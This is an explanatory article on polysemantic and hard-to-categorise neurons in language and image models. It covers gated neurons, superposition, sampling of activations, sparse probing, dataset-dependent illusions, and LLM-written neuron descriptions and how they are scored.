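# Polysemantic and hard-to-categorise neurons in large neural networks

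## What a neuron is and when its role is hard to name

Neurons are the computing units inside an artificial neural network. Each one uses weights set during training to turn a given input into a single number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to work out what role individual neurons play. Some neurons have a clear role, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves. Others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The wider term "hard-to-categorise neuron" covers any neuron that fits no type in a given sorting scheme.

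Early work on deep networks found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. But researchers also reported polysemantic neurons, and from 2022 most of the field treated neurons as too tangled to study directly and turned to features that a second network learns from their activations. Researchers disputed this view in October and November 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role in roughly 90% of cases, counting positive and negative activations separately. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each word or word-piece to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

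### From text to neurons

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the vector and leave what was already there in place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

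r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the token's vector after layer i, a(i) is what attention adds and m(i) is what the MLP layer adds. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

Neurons, in this setting, are the hidden units of the MLP layers. A plain neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, which gives a single reading. It passes the reading through a nonlinearity, a simple curved or bent function, and the result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the activation:

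activation = f(w_in · x)

contribution = activation × w_out

The most familiar nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the reading is 1.5, a ReLU neuron adds 1.5 times its output vector, and if it is −1.5, the neuron adds nothing. The output vector is the same on every token, so only the amount added changes.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

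Many current language models use gated neurons, which compute two values from the residual stream and multiply them. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several versions with a model that had 3,072 plain neurons per MLP layer. Gated neurons need an extra set of weights, so Shazeer used only 2,048 per layer to keep the model the same size. The gated models still predicted missing text better. Log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with a gated version called SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. By then, the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families had all adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes.

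A SwiGLU neuron has a gate reading and an up reading, each a weighted sum with its own weights:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero to a minimum of about −0.28. Four cases show what the multiplication does.

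| Gate reading | Up reading | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | about +5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | about −5.3 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.07 | about −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | −0.07 | about +0.2 |

When the gate is 2, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of the up reading, but when the gate is −4, it is close to zero whatever the up reading.

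An activation of +5.3 adds 5.3 times the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and an activation of −5.3 subtracts the same amount. The inputs that produce positive activations need not be related to those that produce negative ones. For example, positive activations may raise the scores of place names, while negative activations raise the scores of verbs. So inneratom-ai and others call each sign of a neuron's activation a pole and describe each pole separately. A ReLU neuron has only one pole because its activation is never negative.

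Sorting a neuron's activations into positive and negative is sometimes too coarse, because a positive activation can come from two positive readings or two negative ones. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects example texts for all four sign combinations of the gate and up readings, and applies it to a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, using about 20 million tokens of text. The neuron's output vector closely matches the token "again", while both sets of reading weights point away from it. In 67.7% of cases the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative, and the strongest of these activations came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both readings were positive, Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern; the top two examples were the word "door" and the end of "volcanoes". The clearest pattern appeared when both readings were negative,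 about 17% of the time. The largest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". A list of the neuron's strongest positive activations would not have shown this pattern, because examples with two positive readings would have filled the list.

### Why a single neuron might mean anything

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either with one neuron or with a direction across many. A direction is a fixed ratio of activations, such as two parts of one neuron to one part of another. It is hard to define "feature" more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second, any property that people understand, is too strict because a protein-folding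 model such as AlphaFold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one recognisable thing. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of a neuron that fires only for grandmothers. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) specifies that they must be unrelated. This requirement matters because a neuron that fires for spaniels, terriers and poodles has several triggers, but they are all dogs. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one chooses to treat as a single concept.

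It is not obvious that individual neurons should line up with features. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to do so. If we rotated every vector in the stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to cancel the rotation, the model would give identical outputs, but every coordinate would hold something different.

This trick doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have readings (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the readings become about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis also encourages unrelated features to separate into different neurons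 during training, because if two features share a ReLU neuron and one drives the reading below zero, the neuron outputs zero and the other feature is lost too.

Arora and colleagues found a practical sign of this in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that could preserve the model's choice between singular and plural verbs while they held every other unit at its average value. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP layer's output, each of which combines contributions from many neurons. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this gap. Few neurons suffice for this task, but any of them may still respond to other things in other texts. A privileged basis only makes features more likely to align with single neurons.

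### Polysemanticity without superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look slightly active. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features.

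People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as synonyms, but Chan (2024) objects to this in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about why it happens. Chan quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, according to which superposition in neurons implies polysemanticity but not the reverse.

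Features on rotated axes are the simplest counterexample. Suppose two gated neurons represent two features. Feature A sets their activations to (3, 3) and feature B sets them to (3, −3). The first neuron fires for both features, so it looks polysemantic. But the features' directions are at right angles, so a researcher who found the right axes could separate them completely. The sum of the two activations is 6 if A is present and 0 if it is absent, regardless of B, and their difference recovers B in the same way. No change of axes could fully separate three features in two neurons.

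Chan gives several reasons why a network might end up like this. Training may settle on a workable but untidy solution. Features that tend to occur together may share a neuron. The task itself may also call for a mixture, as when a network has to multiply two independent numbers x and y. A natural method for a small ReLU network relies on the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximates each square with a few straight pieces. Some of its neurons then respond to x + y, so they fire when x is large and also when y is large. A researcher who varied one input at a time would take them for polysemantic, although the problem has exactly two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. One could equally say that x + y was the real feature all along.

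Chan had not shown that such cases occur in real models, and thought that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity people observe. Correlated features and necessary mixtures also seem a poor explanation for language-model neurons whose triggers are plainly unrelated. The distinction still matters because a method that finds better axes can fix rotated features but not superposition.

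Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream has no neurons and no privileged basis, but it can hold more features than it has dimensions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects typical well-trained transformers to have something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the MLP neurons.

### Four different complaints

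Cammarata describes "polysemantic" as a broad term for both neurons that seem to have several unrelated roles and neurons that look impossible to understand. In practice it covers at least four problems, any of which could explain a poor score for a neuron's short description.

A neuron is polysemantic in the strict sense when it responds to several things, each of them recognisable. The researcher can name every trigger but can't explain why they share a neuron.

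Chan mentions neurons whose activations show no meaningful pattern, and treats them as a separate obstacle from polysemanticity. Calling such a neuron polysemantic assumes that it has several meanings, though nobody has found any.

Some neurons may track a single property that people have no word for, or that the researcher does not know. A comment under Chan's post describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little physics and is studying a direction in a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction is more active when the system is warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it must be polysemantic, whereas a physicist would recognise entropy in both cases. One can always suppose that an unknown concept unites a neuron's puzzling triggers, so this explanation is hard to rule out but weak on its own. It becomes a serious explanation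 when someone names the concept and uses it to predict what else will activate the neuron.

Finally, a neuron may have a role that its inputs do not reveal. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to fire in unrelated places, where the next word was often "boat". The tool for judging the context used only the preceding text, so it missed the connection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through its negative pole, by subtracting its output vector. From the inputs alone, the software and scripture contexts appear unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

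All four problems make it harder to read a network's computation from its weights. The connection between two neurons depends on how well the earlier neuron's output vector matches the weights the later neuron uses to read the residual stream. If a wheel neuron has a strong positive connection to a car neuron, we can interpret this as wheels counting as evidence for a car. But if each neuron responds to five unrelated features, the single weight between them governs 25 connections between features, as AISafety.info explains. Some of these connections may matter to the model's computation and others may be side effects of features sharing neurons, but the weight is the same for all of them.

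## How to find out that a neuron responds to several things

Researchers usually begin with a neuron's top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly. To find them, they run the network on a large collection of texts or images, record the neuron's activation at every token or image patch, and keep the few examples with the highest activations. A person or a language model then looks for what the examples have in common. The neuron looks monosemantic if they all concern tennis, but polysemantic if some concern tennis, some tax law and some volcanoes.

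Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) note in *DUNE* that a longer list of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly includes weaker firings, and so may capture more of the neuron's concepts. They split neurons in image models into parts with fewer meanings each.

Reading through a neuron's examples is slow, so some researchers sort them automatically. *NeuronScope* (2026) does this for text, and *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) does it for the image classifier ResNet-50. Gupta and Kumar take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most and turn each into a vector with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They then cluster the vectors into two to five groups and compute three scores: how far apart the groups are, how well they match the dataset's labels, and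 how clearly one text description fits each group best. They compare each score with what chance would produce and multiply the three results into a single index. The index was higher for neurons in the network's last block than for neurons in the block before it. When Gupta and Kumar pasted a patch matching one of a neuron's groups into another picture, the neuron's activation rose more than it did with control patches.

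The index has two weaknesses. A neuron with several unrelated triggers gets a low score if the triggers are hard to name, so the rise in the last block may partly mean that later neurons have triggers that are easier to name. The chance comparison for the first score also looks faulty. Gupta and Kumar produce their "random" data by rotating all the vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The rotated vectors form the same groups as the originals, so even a neuron with well-separated groups should do no better than chance on the first score.

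A more basic problem is that the strongest examples may all show just one of the things a neuron responds to. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires for a huge variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only that list would have thought the neuron responded just to that German word fragment.

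### Sampling across the whole activation range

A researcher can include weaker activations as well as the strongest ones by choosing the smallest activation that will count as firing, then drawing examples from everything above it. This often leads to a different conclusion about what the neuron responds to than looking at the strongest activations alone.

For a hypothetical neuron, 90 of the 100 strongest activations occur on examples about tennis, but only 40 of 100 activations drawn at random from its full range do. If we say that a neuron responds to one topic when at least 80% of its examples share that topic, this neuron responds to one topic by the first method and several by the second.

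The result also depends on how the examples are spread over the neuron's activation range. Suppose the neuron fires 100,000 times in the dataset, and only 1,000 of these firings are in the upper half of its range. A random draw will then consist almost entirely of weak firings. If 90% of the strong firings and 40% of the weak ones are about tennis, a random sample of 100 firings will contain about 40 tennis examples. A sample of 50 from each half will contain about 65, and a sample of 100 strong firings about 90.

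Which figure to use depends on how much the weak firings affect the model's output. A firing of 0.5 adds a tenth as much of the neuron's output vector as a firing of 5, so there is reason to give the weaker firing less weight. But weak firings are numerous, so if the invented neuron's strong firings average 5 and its weak ones 0.5, weighting each firing by its activation raises the tennis share only from 40% to 44%.

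Measurements on real models suggest that strong activations matter more. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Other models may depend more on weak activations. inneratom-ai kept only the strongest activations in each layer on each token and allowed the model's prediction error to rise by 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, compared with about 7.8% for the neurons that Tigges and colleagues tested. However, this experiment ranks different neurons on the same token, rather than one neuron's activations across many tokens. An activation that is weak for its neuron may still be among the strongest on its token, so these percentages don't show where to set the cutoff for a particular neuron.

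Cammarata reports that neurons tend to fire weakly for things related to their main subject. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the *Titanic* neuron fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Whether these count as extra jobs depends on how broadly one defines a job. Cammarata says the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job changes with this definition and with the cutoff for weak firings. In smaller samples, looking only at strong firings, Cammarata found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. That standard is easier to meet, because a neuron with two related jobs also passes, so the rise from 90% to 97% isn't due only to the stricter cutoff.

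The same cutoff can mean different things for different neurons. The top 1% of tokens may include many near-zero activations for a neuron that rarely fires, while "at least half the maximum" may leave only a few examples for a neuron with one extreme outlier. Cammarata would rather follow each neuron's natural range than apply one rule to all. This accounts for differences between neurons, but it makes counts from different studies harder to compare.

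### When the meaning changes with the dataset

Sampling more firings doesn't help if the dataset contains only one kind of text. In the best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, an early language model, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final layer's vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 numbers a neuron, although these are not hidden units of an MLP layer.

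Coordinate 221 looked easy to interpret on any one dataset, but its patterns on the three datasets were unrelated. On the Quora questions, its strongest examples were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". On the Wikipedia passages, they were sentences about dated events, including a Battle of Britain pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, they were descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

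To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were a coordinate's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top examples and in 14% of the random lists. Across the four datasets, coordinates had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

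They proposed three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so a simple classifier could tell them apart. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a town might all be farmhouses without "north" meaning "farmhouse". Third, the annotators differed in how many patterns they reported. One found patterns in just over half of the lists, while another recorded an average of 1.6 patterns per list.

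The study also tested random directions, which mix all the coordinates. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of those lists, about the same as for single coordinates. This is limited evidence against MLP neurons, because BERT's final vector, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be special. Shone and Dunlap still list the study among the observations that led researchers away from neurons.

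Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some consistent meaning. In 1.9% of the coordinate-word pairs they tested, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common along the coordinate in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance. Such trends are hard to spot in a list of ten sentences because every sentence contains many other things.

Using more varied text reduces the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, a dataset assembled from many smaller ones, to study neurons that promote a particular next token. Each set of top examples came from at least two of these smaller datasets, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. But according to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest firings all came from one kind of text.

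### Sparse probing

Instead of choosing a neuron and looking for its meaning, a researcher can choose a feature and look for neurons that detect it. This is the idea behind sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to language models in 2023. They labelled tokens according to whether a feature was present, for example whether the text was French, and recorded the activations of every neuron in a layer. They then trained a simple classifier that could use at most k of those neurons:

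score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b

Here each a is a neuron's activation, and the weights w and the constant b are learned. A high score means the feature is probably present. With k = 1, the method picks the single neuron that best detects the feature.

Choosing the k neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an optimisation method that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.

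They judged each classifier on new data. Precision is the share of tokens flagged by the classifier that really have the feature, and recall is the share of tokens with the feature that it flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A neuron that fires on all French text and on an equal amount of other text has, as a detector of French, a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. High recall with low precision may mean that the neuron is polysemantic, or that it responds to a broader feature than the one tested, such as "Romance language".

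Gurnee and colleagues tested seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on more than 100 features. These included programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, such as their occupation.

Gurnee and colleagues found many mixed neurons in early layers. They searched for neurons that fired on one of 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not on either of its words in other combinations. For each compound, they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired for large numbers of unrelated phrases. The model could still identify "social security" by combining several of these neurons. Three neurons in one layer all fired for the phrase, and each also fired for its own set of other phrases. Few other phrases activated all three strongly,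 so the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. The researchers took this as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

Some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fired on it only when the surrounding code was Go. Setting a neuron's activation to zero harmed predictions mostly in that neuron's own context. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French by an average of 8%, while removing one neuron in the largest model raised it by only 0.2%.

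Gurnee and colleagues did not think they could prove these neurons were monosemantic. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not fire on code comments. Rare triggers were even harder to rule out, because random samples of text might never include them.

A high score can hide a neuron's other triggers. One neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other text with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its firings. Most of the rest were on section headings. The test included few headings because the researchers drew the non-title tokens at random. If one token in 1,000 belongs to a heading, a random sample of 1,000 tokens contains about one heading token, which hardly affects the score. But across a whole collection of papers, headings can easily outnumber titles. Headings are closely related to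 titles, so this neuron may simply respond to headings of all kinds, though the same test could also have missed an unrelated trigger.

A feature that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model could represent this with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. The three together would detect the combination well, even though each would detect it poorly alone and none of them is polysemantic.

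These findings contributed to the view that early layers have more neurons that respond to several features, and middle layers more that respond to just one. But the findings come from older models without gated neurons, and they don't show how common either kind of neuron is in current models with gated neurons. The method also finds neurons only for features that someone has thought to label.

### One range of activations for each concept

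Researchers often check whether a neuron fires for a concept but ignore how strongly. If a neuron fired at around 2 for sport and around 5 for business, they could tell the two apart by the strength of its activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Like the BERT study, it uses "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the vector that a layer passes on, so its results concern those coordinates and not MLP neurons.

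Haider and colleagues used texts with known labels, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business or technology, and recorded each coordinate's values separately for every label. The values for one label usually formed a roughly normal distribution, or bell curve. In Llama, the curves were almost perfectly symmetrical on average, with tails slightly heavier than normal. Depending on the dataset, between 91% and nearly 100% of coordinates deviated from normality by no more than the 10% the researchers allowed.

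They then assigned each concept a range around its average value μ:

range = μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If a coordinate averages 2 on sports stories with a standard deviation of 0.4, its sports range runs from 1 to 3. This range covers almost 99% of the values if they follow a normal distribution. To remove "sport" from the model, they set the coordinate to zero only when its value fell inside this range.

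They compared this with setting the same coordinates to zero on every input. They altered half of the coordinates in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 and 30% in that of Llama. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the topic they were trying to remove and on the other topics.

| Model and dataset | Target topic, always zero | Target topic, range only | Other topics, always zero | Other topics, range only |
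|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news (4 topics) | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles (14 topics) | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news (4 topics) | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia articles (14 topics) | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Both methods removed the target topic about equally well, but the range method did less damage to the other topics and to Llama's general ability to predict text. In the encyclopedia experiment, Llama's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 12.2 when the coordinates were always set to zero and to 7.9 with the range method. Some of this advantage is to be expected, because the range method changes fewer values. The range method still lowered Llama's accuracy on the other encyclopedia topics by 66 points.

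A likely reason is that the ranges in Llama overlap heavily. Haider and colleagues call the overlap between concepts minimal, but their measurements vary widely between models. On the encyclopedia articles, 86% of concept pairs in BERT overlapped by less than 25%, compared with 67% in GPT-2 and 27% in Llama. On a dataset of emotions, only 4% of pairs in Llama overlapped so little, and 42% overlapped by more than 75%. The width of the ranges makes this worse. If two concepts have normal distributions with the same spread and their averages are one standard deviation apart, the range for the first also contains about 93% of the values for the second.

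Separate activation ranges for different topics wouldn't prove that a coordinate responds to several properties, either. Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of money. It might fire strongly on business news, moderately on sports stories about transfer fees and hardly at all on science stories. Each topic would have its own average activation, but the neuron would still respond to only one property. Haider and colleagues count a coordinate as polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30% by average size for more than one topic. By this rule, a coordinate that is large on nearly all text would also count as polysemantic.

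### One word with two meanings

Some neurons look polysemantic because they respond to a word that has several meanings. If a neuron fires for both a bank that lends money and a bank beside a river, a score based on meaning counts these as two unrelated concepts, but the neuron may just be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how much this affects the evidence for polysemanticity in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*.

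Researchers took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different meanings, from a collection of sentences in which people had marked each word's sense. They then compared MLP activations at the chosen word in four kinds of sentence pair.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

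Ait Hou and Hwa found that neuron activations were more similar for one word used in two senses, such as "bank", than for two synonyms. If neurons responded mainly to meaning, the synonyms should have produced the more similar activations. The pattern held in all nine models they tested: GPT-2 in two sizes, BERT, ELECTRA, three Pythia models and LLaMA-2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. The gap was widest in early layers and generally shrank in later ones.

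They express the gap as a share of the full range of similarity:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

With invented similarities of 0.25 and 0.12 in the numerator, and 0.30 and 0.05 in the denominator, R is (0.25 − 0.12) / (0.30 − 0.05), or 0.52. A positive value means that a shared word contributes more than a shared meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

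Much of this effect may already be present in the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated R from these vectors and got 0.71 for GPT-2. They argue that the MLP layers amplify the effect, but in GPT-2 only the first layer exceeds the starting value, and in BERT and ELECTRA even the first layer is below it. The direction of processing also matters. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-2 process text from left to right, so when a sentence begins "The bank", a neuron has little basis at that point for distinguishing the two meanings of "bank". BERT and ELECTRA can also use the words that follow, and their R falls more steeply with depth, although it never reaches zero.

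Ait Hou and Hwa also checked individual neurons in GPT-2. For words with two senses, they identified neurons that fired reliably for a particular word and much less for others, without using any information about meaning. About 67% of these neurons hardly distinguished between the word's two senses, and only 0.1% distinguished them strongly. For neurons that did separate the senses, replacing their activations with their averages mainly hurt predictions for the sense to which they responded more strongly. The same replacement had little effect on predictions for either sense when the neurons did not separate them.

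In a test of standard polysemanticity scores on sentences containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word and not a different concept. This is a percentage of input pairs from those sentences, so it does not mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are mislabelled. A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" and also for volcanoes is still polysemantic after the "bank" pairs are set aside.

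The effect on the number of neurons was much smaller. Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the overlap they would expect from shared words from the scores, and 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic. The average across layers was 10.4%. They regard these figures as lower bounds because they corrected for only the 50 clearest word detectors per word. The correction needs sentences with word senses already marked, so it can't be used on most large collections of text. A simpler precaution is to check whether a neuron's seemingly unrelated examples contain the same word before treating them as different concepts.

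## Describing a neuron in words and scoring the description

A large language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore use other language models to write the descriptions and test each description by using it to predict when the neuron will fire. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the neuron's top-activating examples from a large body of text.
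2. Show some of these examples to a second model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a third model, the simulator, along with excerpts that the explainer has not seen. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
4. Compare the predictions with the neuron's actual activations.

The score is usually the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers:

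score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

Here pᵢ is the predicted activation on token i, aᵢ is the actual activation, and p̄ and ā are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron fires at 4 on words about tennis and 8 on words about volcanoes, and the test text has ten tokens.

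| Tokens | Actual activation | Predicted from "tennis" | Predicted from "volcanoes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 about tennis | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 about volcanoes | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 about other things | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.88** |

For the "tennis" label, the average prediction is 0.8 and the average activation is 2.4. The top of the fraction comes to 12.8 and the bottom to √(25.6 × 102.4) = 51.2, so the score is 0.25. The label is right about every tennis token but misses the neuron's strongest firings. The "volcanoes" label misses just as many tokens but scores 0.88 because the firings it misses are weaker. A low score can therefore be a sign of a second meaning, but a neuron may also have one when its label scores high.

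Bağcı and colleagues examined three neurons in Gemma 3 270M whose descriptions scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. All three responded to several kinds of text. The neuron whose description scored 0.93 fired on both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

### Early results on GPT-2 XL

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any firings to predict. The researchers therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

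Most descriptions scored poorly. The average was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to zero. The OpenAI researchers reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 but called most of them "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's.

We can't use these scores to work out how many neurons are polysemantic. OpenAI listed polysemanticity as one possible reason a short description might fail, along with concepts that people have no words for. The explainer and simulator also introduced error, since scores rose when the researchers used a more capable explainer.

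Bills and colleagues also searched for directions across many neurons that were easier to describe. They started with a random direction, generated a description of it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht's class notes on the work, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give average scores for layer 10 of 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The result shows that some directions in the layer are easy to describe, but because the search adjusted these directions to raise their scores, a typical direction may be no easier to describe than a typical neuron.

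### Testing the best descriptions for errors

Later in 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions were accurate. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

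To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether they fit the description. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its description, and the description fit only 50% of the phrases on which the neuron fired. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired descriptions with random neurons.

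A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the false negatives may have been weak activations that the description was never meant to cover.

They also explained how such descriptions could get high scores. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong half the time, but the simulator's score suffers only if "2001" appears in the test text. The test used five top-activating excerpts, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

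1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing test sentences that included phrases such as "2001".

A description can also be accurate without identifying anything the model uses. To test for this, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another. Given "The year after 2000 is", a model should answer 2001. If some neurons represent the year, copying their activations from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers tried similar swaps in tasks on unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and capital cities.

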